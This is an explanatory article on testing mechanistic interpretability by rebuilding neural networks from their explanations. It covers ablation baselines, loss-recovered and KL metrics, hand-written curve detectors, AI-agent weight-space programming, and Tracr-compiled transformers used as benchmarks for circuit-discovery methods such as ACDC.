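# Rebuilding a neural network from its explanation as a test of mechanistic understanding

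## What does it mean to rebuild a network from its explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. People design the training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs are good. Nobody designs the resulting computation, so researchers have to find out afterwards what any particular group of weights does. They express their findings as explanations, such as that certain units detect curves in an image or that certain parts of a language model look up the capital of a country.

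The rebuild test is one way to check such an explanation. Researchers use the explanation to build anything from a single part to a complete new network, then compare its behaviour with the original's. If the explanation is correct and leaves out nothing important, the behaviour should match. Researchers have run this test in quite different ways, so their results are hard to compare without knowing how much of the original network they kept and how they measured the match.

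### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Between input and output, each position has its own long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The list starts as a code for the token at that position, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

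h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting code and each bracket holds what one layer adds. The Attn terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how well that position matches the others it can read from, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP terms come from feedforward layers (MLP is short for multilayer perceptron), which transform the information at each position separately. A feedforward layer multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

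An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes at some internal point while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input. A single entry in an activation (a "neuron") may respond to several unrelated things, so explaining activations one neuron at a time often fails. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that should each stand for one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to some explanation, carries out a particular behaviour.

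Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which removes what varies between inputs but keeps what is constant. Resampling, or patching, replaces it with its value on another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" with an activation patched in from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carried information about which country the prompt named. If the answer doesn't change, the component may still matter, because the swap preserves anything it contributes to both prompts, such as the information that the answer is a city.

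The choice between these matters because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, interventions of this kind can push a model into states that did not occur in training and so produce odd behaviour. An activation of all zeros may well be such a state. If so, the damage after zero ablation comes partly from the missing information and partly from giving later layers unfamiliar input.

### Plausible explanations and Feynman's standard

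Rebuilding a network is worth the trouble because interpretability has a history of convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. The simplest way to explain a feature is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and describe what they have in common, but people find common patterns very easily. Sharkey and colleagues note that this method yields plausible descriptions even for directions that researchers pick arbitrarily. When Bolukbasi and colleagues tried it on BERT, an early language model, human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

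An explanation can also fit every example and still be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word stop" scores highly under one automated method, because it covers all the true cases and the method does little to penalise false ones. A detector built from that explanation would also fire on "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop".

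An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. An analysis may correctly find that a certain feedforward layer retrieves facts about Paris, yet miss other parts of the network that contribute to the same answer. Barez and colleagues list this among the main limitations of mechanistic work, since it is hard to tell whether the computation someone has found is sufficient or is one of several working together. A rebuild tests for this because it leaves out any part that nobody explained or carried over from the original, so that part can't contribute to the answer.

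People usually credit the underlying idea to the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The principle is older, though. *A library of mammalian effector modules for synthetic morphology*, a paper from synthetic biology, where the line is popular, traces it to the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who died in 1744. Preskill (2018), in *Feynman After 40*, connects the line with how Feynman taught. In 1987 Feynman described the six-vertex model, a problem from mathematical physics, to a small group of beginning graduate students and told them to solve it without looking up any references. After some weeks without notable progress, he showed them his own solution. They then tried the eight-vertex model, which neither the students nor Feynman could solve, although the physicist Rodney Baxter already had. In these exercises, "create" meant working out a solution from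 one's own understanding, without looking at the existing one.

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, applied the line to machine learning and suggested that in some settings, a good test of understanding might be whether a person could recreate the whole system, "given expert help and allowing some reasonable tolerance". Those two allowances cause most of the difficulty. Help can include pieces of the original, and in the extreme case a person could rebuild the system perfectly by copying all its weights, without understanding it. Tolerance depends on what the tester decides to measure.

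### What the builder keeps

The explanation does not account for any part of the original network that the builder keeps. The experiments come in four forms, which differ in what the builder keeps.

**Building a new network from a description** keeps the least of the original network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves, then wrote the weights of a new network by hand on the same principles, reusing none of the trained weights. On synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, the handmade curve neurons approximated the trained ones. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, rather than people, write the weights of networks directly in code, with no training. Claude Opus 5.5 then described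 the best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of the agent rebuilt the network from only that description and the task.

Even here, the fresh session has the task itself and everything the language model already contains about, for instance, sorting or multiplication, so a good rebuild might owe little to the 200 words. Any experiment of this kind therefore needs a control in which the builder has no description, and Mehta and colleagues ran one.

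**Replacing a component with a readable substitute** leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this to one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They first trained a transcoder, a much wider layer that imitates the original but has only a few units active at a time (here 32 out of 32,768). A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit from examples of text that activated the unit. A language model then used each explanation and the current text to predict how strongly the unit should be active, and these predictions replaced the first half of the transcoder.

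The rebuilt network kept all of Pythia's other layers. It also kept the transcoder's output matrix, which determines what each active unit adds to the residual stream, and a shortcut that passes the layer's input through a single matrix straight to its output. Paulo and Belrose also adjusted the predictions for each unit so that their overall distribution matched that of the true activations, which brought in a little more information from the original. The sentences only had to account for when each unit is active, because the original weights determined what the unit does next. Replacement models extend this approach by replacing all of a model's feedforward layers with transcoders while keeping its attention heads.

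Researchers usually test circuits by **keeping the explained part of the network and ablating the rest**. This is a rebuild only in a loose sense, because the remaining parts keep their original weights. If the circuit still produces the behaviour on its own, the explanation has identified parts that suffice for it. But a circuit could pass even if the account of what its attention heads compute is wrong or missing, so the test gives evidence about where the computation happens much more than about how it works.

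The kept material can also be larger than it looks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feature-finding methods, describes circuits that Marks and colleagues built from sparse-autoencoder features. These circuits include "error nodes", which hold the part of each activation that the features don't capture. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model's behaviour, so the interpretable part of the circuit depends on a part that nobody has interpreted. The survey also describes a kind of replacement model, built for a single prompt, that is guaranteed to match the original exactly because its error nodes supply everything the transcoders miss.

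**Recovering activations from an explanation** means reconstructing the numbers inside the network rather than a working component. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. Guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

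The reconstructing model starts as a copy of the target model's first layers, up to the layer that the activation comes from. It therefore already has the layers that the target uses to turn text into activations of that kind, and only needs the text as input to run them. The reconstruction objective also does not require the text to be readable, or the reconstructor to use it in line with what it means to a human. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both models on summaries of text and by adding a penalty during later training.

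### Measuring the match

The fraction of variance explained compares activations, while the other forms of the test mostly compare outputs. A language model's output is a set of probabilities, one for each token. As an invented example, suppose there are only three possible tokens. The original network gives Paris 0.60, Lyon 0.30 and Nice 0.10, and the rebuilt one gives Paris 0.40, Lyon 0.35 and Nice 0.25.

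The crudest comparison is top-token agreement, which measures how often the two networks rank the same token first. Here they agree because both rank Paris first, but the measure doesn't capture that the rebuilt network gives Paris a much lower probability.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses all the probabilities. Writing P for the original's probabilities and Q for the rebuild's, it is

KL = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

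with the sum running over every token. It equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example it comes to about 0.105, using natural logarithms.

Cross-entropy loss compares a network's predictions with the text instead of with the other network's predictions. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text, and lower is better. If the text continues with Paris, the original's loss is 0.51 and the rebuild's is 0.92. If it continues with Lyon, the original's loss is 1.20 and the rebuild's is 1.05, so the rebuild scores better on that token because it differs from the network it is supposed to copy. Over many tokens, these differences can cancel, so two networks with the same average loss may be making different predictions. The loss shows whether a rebuild predicts the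 text as well as the original does, but KL divergence is the better guide to whether it makes the same predictions.

Raw losses are awkward to judge, however. Is a rise from 3.0 to 3.35 small? Researchers usually answer by placing the result on a scale between the intact network and a damaged one:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched network, L_explained is the loss with the explanation's version in place, and L_ablated is the loss with the same part ablated, leaving nothing useful there. The score is 1 if the explained version does as well as the original, 0 if it does only as well as the ablation, and negative if it does worse. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, use algebraically equivalent formulas, and both compute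 L_ablated with zero ablation. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the three losses come from running the model on 1,000 held-out stretches of text, once untouched, once with the chosen activation set to zero, and once with the autoencoder's reconstruction in its place.

The score depends heavily on L_ablated, the loss of the ablated network. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the explained loss is 3.35. If the ablated network has a loss of 10.0, the score is (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.65 / 7.0, or 95% recovered. If it has a loss of 3.5, the score is (3.5 − 3.35) / (3.5 − 3.0) = 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%. The explanation and the rebuilt network's behaviour are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the baseline does.

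The sum at the start shows why baselines differ this much. Setting the residual stream to zero at some layer deletes every term up to that point, including the code for the input token, and the loss rises sharply. Setting one feedforward layer to zero deletes only that layer's term. Gao and colleagues put the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder into the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% by the zero-ablation score. Yet the resulting loss was what one would expect from a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They warn that even a very poor explanation can score well against such a destructive baseline, and they prefer to report the equivalent compute.

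Paulo and Belrose also measured against zero ablation, but they ablated only one feedforward layer. This is a far stricter baseline, and their sentence explanations barely beat it. Comparing that result with the 98.2% therefore doesn't show how much better one explanation is than the other, even though both baselines are called zero ablation. A figure like "95% recovered" is nearly meaningless unless the reader knows which part the researchers ablated and what they replaced it with. The raw losses are also useful to have.

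## Has a network been rebuilt from a description alone?

Researchers have rebuilt one part of a trained image network from a description, as well as whole networks that an AI agent had written by hand. No published study seems to have done this for a whole trained network. Both successes are also heavily qualified, because the person who rebuilt the trained part had spent a long time studying the original, and the agent was told to keep its networks easy to understand.

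### Curve detectors written by hand

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a family of neurons in an early layer. Each responds to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover all orientations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced this line of research, gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. For example, when the researchers rotated an image that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family became active. The last piece of evidence was a curve detector that the researchers had written themselves.

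To write it, they first had to know how the trained network works. They traced the weights backwards from the curve detectors to the input and found that the network assembles curves in stages. The first stage is Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. These combine into rough lines, then into clean lines and simple early curves, and finally into curves. At each stage, a neuron has strong positive weights from the earlier detectors that lie along its shape. An early curve detector therefore excites a full curve detector when it detects a piece of curve at the right position and angle.

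Chris Olah then wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network according to this account, and Nick Cammarata extended the result for *Curve Circuits*. The resulting network has hundreds of neurons across five layers and around 50,000 weights, but the rules for setting them are comparatively short because each family of neurons consists of rotated copies of roughly the same neuron. A rule for one copy also gives the weights of the others.

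*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a philosophical analysis that uses this work as a case study, describes how the researchers compared the two networks. They measured responses to synthetic curves and used feature visualization, which searches for an image that activates a given neuron as strongly as possible. The resemblance was close, but the handmade detectors were not robust to changes in colour and texture, which the trained ones handle well. Part of the difference may come from the many smaller weights in the original circuit, whose role Olah and colleagues said they did not understand.

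Rabiza concludes that the researchers' account accurately reflects how the curve circuit is organised. This seems right for the main path from edges to curves, because the researchers read that path off the trained weights. But the match in behaviour is weaker evidence than it appears. Gabor filters and line detectors are textbook ideas in vision research, so someone who had never looked inside InceptionV1 could also have built a curve detector from them. We don't know how closely that detector would have matched the network's behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much of the resemblance came from studying the network.

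Olah and colleagues call their rebuild a "cleanroom reimplementation". In software, the term usually means that the programmer has never seen the original and works only from someone else's specification. Olah set the weights without copying the trained ones, but he had made the first discoveries about how the trained curve neurons work. The rebuild therefore tested what he knew, which may be more than anyone had written down.

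### Rebuilding from 200 words

Mehta and colleagues separated the two roles, so that the builder never sees the original. In their method, interpretable weight-space programming, the agent starts each task with a small transformer. The agent may not train it, so after each attempt it sees its score on 200 examples and revises the code itself, for 30 to 50 rounds. Its instructions are to give the weights a structure that people can understand, with a low number of parameters as a rough guide.

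Thirteen tasks were algorithmic, such as multiplying five-digit numbers or sorting digits, and four were language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, every algorithmic run produced a network that answered all 2,000 hidden test questions correctly. The agent usually reached near-perfect accuracy within the first tenth of its rounds and spent the rest shrinking the network, on average from about 3,400 parameters to about 200.

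One of these networks finds the smallest prime factor of a number below 100,000. Given 03127, it should output 00053. The network first turns the five digits into a single number by multiplying them by 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 and adding the results. Attention weights must sum to one, so the attention head uses those multipliers divided by 11,111, and the network multiplies the total by 11,111 afterwards to get 3,127. The feedforward layer has one neuron for each of the 65 primes up to 316, which is enough because any non-prime number in this range has a prime factor that small. Each neuron divides the number by its own prime and is active only if the result is a whole number. For 3,127, the neurons for 53 and 59 are both active, and the smaller prime suppresses the larger. If no neuron is active, the number is itself prime and the network copies it to the output.

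Claude's description of this network is 181 words long but extremely dense, with formulas and exact constants, so a 200-word limit restricts information less than it seems to. Claude also wrote the descriptions from the code that sets the weights, which is much easier to read than the weights themselves.

Fresh sessions then rebuilt each network twice from its description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100% on the hidden questions, and the rebuilt language networks lost about 1.4 percentage points on average. To check for cheating, Mehta and colleagues reran the code of the rebuilt networks on altered task data. None of the weights changed, so no session had fitted its network to the data.

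### The control without a description

Those accuracies are evidence for the descriptions only if the sessions needed them, and language models can write working networks without a description. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a case from Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. The model wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, with no way to run code. Its network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of standard reinforcement learning.

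Mehta and colleagues ran control sessions with the task but no description. These also reached 100% on all 13 algorithmic tasks, so accuracy on those tasks is no evidence that the descriptions helped. Comparing individual answers provides no evidence either, because every correct network gives the same answers however it computes them.

The rebuilt networks differed from the controls in size. They had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals (a geometric mean, the usual way to average ratios), while the controls had 2,043 times as many. For an original with 166 parameters, the median size of the smallest perfect networks, that would mean about 290 parameters with the description and about 340,000 without it. Compact designs are hard to find, as the original agent spent most of its rounds looking for them, so the descriptions conveyed something useful.

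It is less clear that the descriptions conveyed the method. The controls did not have to be compact. Many of the descriptions also give the number of layers, attention heads or neurons, so a builder could get the size about right while misunderstanding the rest. A fairer control would give the builder the same size limits with no account of how the network works, or a description of a different network for the same task.

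The language tasks provide better evidence because networks make mistakes on them, and two networks can make different mistakes. The rebuilds correlated with their originals at 0.74 on average and the controls at 0.51. Mehta and colleagues describe this as a correlation between predictions in the main text, but as a correlation between errors in a figure caption. Correlation between errors is the more demanding measure, because two accurate networks agree on most examples anyway. In the caption, they report a difference of 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.26. The descriptions evidently affected which mistakes the rebuilt networks made, though with only four tasks it is hard to say how general this is.

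Control networks written without any knowledge of the original still had a correlation of 0.51 with it, probably because the same language model wrote them and because some sentences are hard for any simple set of rules. The correlation of 0.74 is therefore much less impressive than it would be if the controls had scored zero.

One language task was to sort questions by the kind of answer they need. Its controls included lists of hand-written rules with 207 million parameters, which can score better than the original network. A rebuild test that measured only accuracy would rank these controls above a faithful reconstruction, even though they are poor copies of the network.

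### Where 200 words run out

Mehta and colleagues applied the same check to much larger programs that predict brain activity. For the visual cortex, an agent wrote a program that computes 9,996 numerical features of an image, such as how sharply the contours bend. A linear regression uses these features to predict the response a brain scanner records in each small region of a person's visual cortex. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over regions and five people.

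The original program scored 0.488. Four fresh sessions rebuilt it from a 185-word description, and their versions averaged 0.451, or 92% of the original's score. But Gabor filters with a standard normalization step already reach 0.430, so the rebuilds recovered only 37% of the original's gain over that baseline. Mehta and colleagues also fitted a new regression to the brain data for each rebuild, which made the task easier because the description had to convey the features but not how they relate to the brain.

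They used existing vision models as reference points here instead of a no-description control. After they removed the part of each prediction that the Gabor filters explained, the rebuilds' predictions correlated with the original's at 0.64 to 0.69. A layer of AlexNet, an older trained image network that predicts brain responses slightly better than the rebuilds do, correlated at only 0.50. So the description carried something specific to the original program. Yet the rebuilds correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.77 to 0.83, than with the original. The separate sessions filled the gaps in the text in similar ways that differed from the original code.

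Mehta and colleagues also described and rebuilt the best program at each of eight points in the search. The first was only a random projection of the pixels. Across the other seven, the originals grew from 373 to 865 lines and improved from 0.467 to 0.488, while the rebuilds stayed between 0.445 and 0.470. Once the program was complicated enough, descriptions limited to 200 words mostly failed to convey further improvements.

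Rebuilt programs that predict brain responses to spoken stories also fell short, and kept 87% of the original performance on average and only 75% in the worst case. The programs that lost most relied on long word lists, which, as Mehta and colleagues put it, "a description can name but not list".

A third set of brain recordings, from electrodes in patients hearing everyday sounds, did have controls built without the description. The rebuilds' predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the original's, compared with 0.50 for the controls. The rebuilds' feature counts were also close to the original's 3,852, while the controls had at most 1,478 features. The difference in feature counts means very little, because the description begins by giving the number 3,852.

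### Would it work on a trained network?

The original networks in these experiments were unusually easy to describe. The agent that wrote them had instructions to make them understandable, and a second agent audited them for clarity. On the algorithmic and language tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original, described it and rebuilt it, so the builder probably shared the writer's habits. Ordinary training has none of these advantages. It adjusts weights to improve the outputs, whether or not the resulting computation has a short description, and it leaves no readable source code to summarise.

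The experiments therefore show that describing and rebuilding can work when a short description exists, but they give little reason to think that trained networks have one. If anything, the brain models are evidence against this, since the copies fell further behind the originals as the programs grew, even though an agent had written every line to be readable. Mehta and colleagues leave the explanation of trained black-box models to future work. Compilers that turn a known program into transformer weights don't address this harder problem either, but researchers who extract programs from trained transformers work on it directly.

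According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues gave the language model Astra the raw weights of four trained game-playing networks, and it correctly named the game each one played. But a game's name is far too little information to reconstruct how a particular network plays it.

Liu and Yang (2026) came closest to a rebuild test on trained networks in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of the datasets they planted a known relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula to reproduce its predictions. Liu and Yang then compared the formula's predictions with the network's.

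With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, Astra became unreliable. In one set of three runs, it found an interaction between two laboratory values only once, and the formulas explained 33% to 39% of the variance in the network's output. When Astra could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and the formulas explained 88% to 98% of the variance.

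This successfully reconstructed a trained network's behaviour, but the same session studied the network and wrote the formula. Nobody tested whether the written explanation was enough for a fresh session to do the same. More importantly, Astra did just as well when Liu and Yang hid the weights and let it see only the network's predictions. The networks had 20 inputs and responded smoothly to them, so Astra could work out a good formula by trying different patients and observing the predicted risk. A formula found this way can match the network almost perfectly without containing any information about how the network computes its answer.

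## What do networks compiled from known programs show?

Researchers can check whether an explanation of a trained network predicts its outputs, but they can't check it against the network's true computation, because nobody knows what that is. They can instead write a short program and use a compiler to turn it into transformer weights that carry it out, without any training. They then know what every part of the network does and can test whether an interpretability method finds it.

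### A programming language for transformers

Programs to be compiled into transformers are usually written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They cited Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" as part of their motivation. Other researchers had trained transformers to do multi-step logical reasoning without finding out how the transformers did it, so Weiss and colleagues wrote a program for a similar task using only steps that a transformer can perform.

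Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry for each position in the input. A program starts with two sequences: *tokens*, which is the input itself, and *indices*, which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hello", *tokens* is h, e, l, l, o and *indices* is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The program builds new sequences from these using elementwise, select and aggregate operations.

Elementwise operations work on each position separately. Adding 1 to *indices* gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and checking whether each token is "l" gives false, false, true, true, false. These operations correspond to feedforward layers, which also process each position separately.

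A select operation compares all pairs of positions, including each position with itself, and records which pairs meet some condition. If the condition is "has the same token", each "l" in "hello" selects both l's, and each other letter selects only itself. For each position, an aggregate operation then averages some value over the positions it selected. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head. The selection determines which positions the head reads from, and the average is what the head outputs, with equal weight on each selected position.

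RASP also excludes operations that a transformer can't perform. For example, a program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each RASP operation has a counterpart in the network, so a program for a task also gives an upper bound on the number of layers and heads that a transformer needs for it.

### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler for RASP, which they describe in *Tracr*. Their main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". With the variables renamed for clarity, it has three lines:

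```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x, a, c, x, this gives:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
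| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| fraction | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps. It first traces the program to determine which values depend on which. Here *is_x* depends on the tokens, and *fraction* depends on *is_x* and the positions.

It then works out every value that each variable could take, which is possible because a compiled network has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. With at most four tokens, for instance, *fraction* can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.

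In the third step, Tracr translates each operation into a network component. The line for *is_x* becomes a feedforward layer that works as a lookup table. The select and aggregate operations become an attention head. An attention head computes its weights with an exponential function, so no weight can be exactly zero, but Tracr uses large scores to make the weights of unselected positions almost zero. At position 2, the three selected positions each get a score of 100 and position 3 gets 0. Each selected position therefore has e^100 times the weight of position 3, and the three weights are each almost exactly 1/3. Tracr also puts a marker at the start of every input and gives it a score of 50, so that the head reads from the marker only when the program selects nothing.

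The fourth step assigns the components to layers so that every value is computed before another component uses it. The attention head uses *is_x*, so it has to come after the feedforward layer that computes *is_x*. But Tracr's networks always begin with attention, so the result has, in order, an idle attention layer, the feedforward layer for *is_x*, the attention layer for *fraction*, and an idle feedforward layer.

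Next, Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any layer. In this example the residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one holds *is_x* and one holds *fraction*. Finally, Tracr generates the weight matrices that read from and write to the correct parts of the stream. The result is a standard transformer without the usual rescaling step between layers.

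With a few changes to the programs, Lindner and colleagues could compile solutions to every task in the original RASP paper, including sorting and checking whether brackets balance.

### Scoring methods against a known answer

Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar object. Compiled networks can serve as the familiar object. To test a method for finding the circuit behind a behaviour, researchers can run it on a compiled network and count how many of the true connections it finds.

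*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, a method that starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. At each connection, ACDC replaces the activation with one from a different input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

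They scored the method by the area under a curve (AUC), which summarises how well it separates true connections from the rest across many thresholds. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. They tested two compiled networks, one for the fraction of x's and one for reversing a list. They also tested three circuits that people had found by hand in trained language models. These complete Python documentation, continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and work out who received an object (indirect object identification, or IOI). For each, they tried ACDC both with activations from another input and with zeros:

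| Network | Source of the "true" circuit | AUC, other input's activations | AUC, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's | Program | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal | Program | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Python documentation | Human analysis | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Later year | Human analysis | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | Human analysis | 0.869 | 0.539 |

On the compiled networks, zero ablation recovered both circuits perfectly, while swapping activations did badly. Swapping misses whatever both inputs share, including the position numbers, so Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the swapped activations to detect components that depend only on position. They also filled in the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, which lowers scores, so the score of 0.200 doesn't necessarily mean the method did worse than guessing.

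On the language models, swapping did better in all three cases. Zeroing probably did better on the compiled networks because an idle component in a Tracr network already outputs zeros, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Components in trained networks rarely output exactly zero, even when they contribute nothing to the task. A researcher who chose between the two ablations using only compiled networks would therefore have picked the worse one for language models, at least as judged by the human analyses, which Conmy and colleagues warn are not fully reliable.

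Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" for a method. These results suggest that such success should not be required even as a minimum, since ACDC with swapped activations failed on compiled networks but did well on language models. Compiled programs this small are also no longer useful for comparing good methods, since *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports a method that recovered both circuits perfectly.

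### Are compiled networks too tidy?

The main objection to this evidence is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Trained networks are also thought to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), whereas Tracr keeps every variable separate. *TracrBench* (2024) describes its 121 compiled transformers as unsuitable for developing new methods, partly for this reason. Networks that language models write by hand can be just as sparse. Only about 4% of the weights are non-zero in the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote, according to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

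Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to map the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all the other weights fixed. The training penalised any difference from the original network in the final output and in the output of each layer.

For the fraction program, 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded the features for the tokens a, b and c, which don't matter for counting x's. It mostly kept separate dimensions for *is_x* and *fraction*, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. This is roughly what researchers expect superposition to look like in trained networks.

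The compressed sorting network was less faithful. For each number, the sorting program counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's target position, and then moves it there. For 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. The compiled network stores each target position as a list with a 1 in the right place and zeros elsewhere, but the compressed network apparently stored it as a single number. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled network's, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

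Even a network that started from a known program, and was trained directly to keep the same internal values, changed how it represented one of them. Comparing outputs alone would not have revealed this. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the program then no longer describes the network exactly. Gupta and colleagues add that compression does not change the basic structure, so components that were entirely zero stay in the network.

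Gupta and colleagues took a different approach and trained new transformers from scratch, using compiled ones to control what happens inside. They assign each component of the compiled network to a component of the new network, which also has spare attention heads with no assigned role. Training then has three goals:

- The new network should give the right answers.
- If the researchers replace an assigned component's activation with its value on another input, and do the same in the compiled network, the two outputs should match.
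- If they do this to a spare component, the output should not change.

Suppose the input is x, a, c, x and the researchers replace the value of *is_x* with its value for the input a, a, a, a. The compiled network then outputs 0 at every position, because there are no x's left to count. The new network should also output 0s when the same swap is made in its matching component. An earlier version of this training lacked the third goal, and components outside the intended circuit affected the answers.

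InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one based on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's are. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC rejected, the InterpBench networks' accuracy also changed more like that of ordinary networks than Tracr's did.

The circuit in these networks may not be fully known. Replacing components outside it with their average activation had almost no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes had an effect. In one network, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the answer about 75% of the time. The training allows this because a component outside the circuit can add the same constant for every input and still meet the third goal, and only zero ablation removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues say that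 this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Someone who rebuilt a network from the official circuit alone could leave out constants that the original needs.

On InterpBench, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but an improved form did about as well as ACDC. Some of these differences may be a side effect of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. The weaker methods rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and the gradients in these networks were unusually small.

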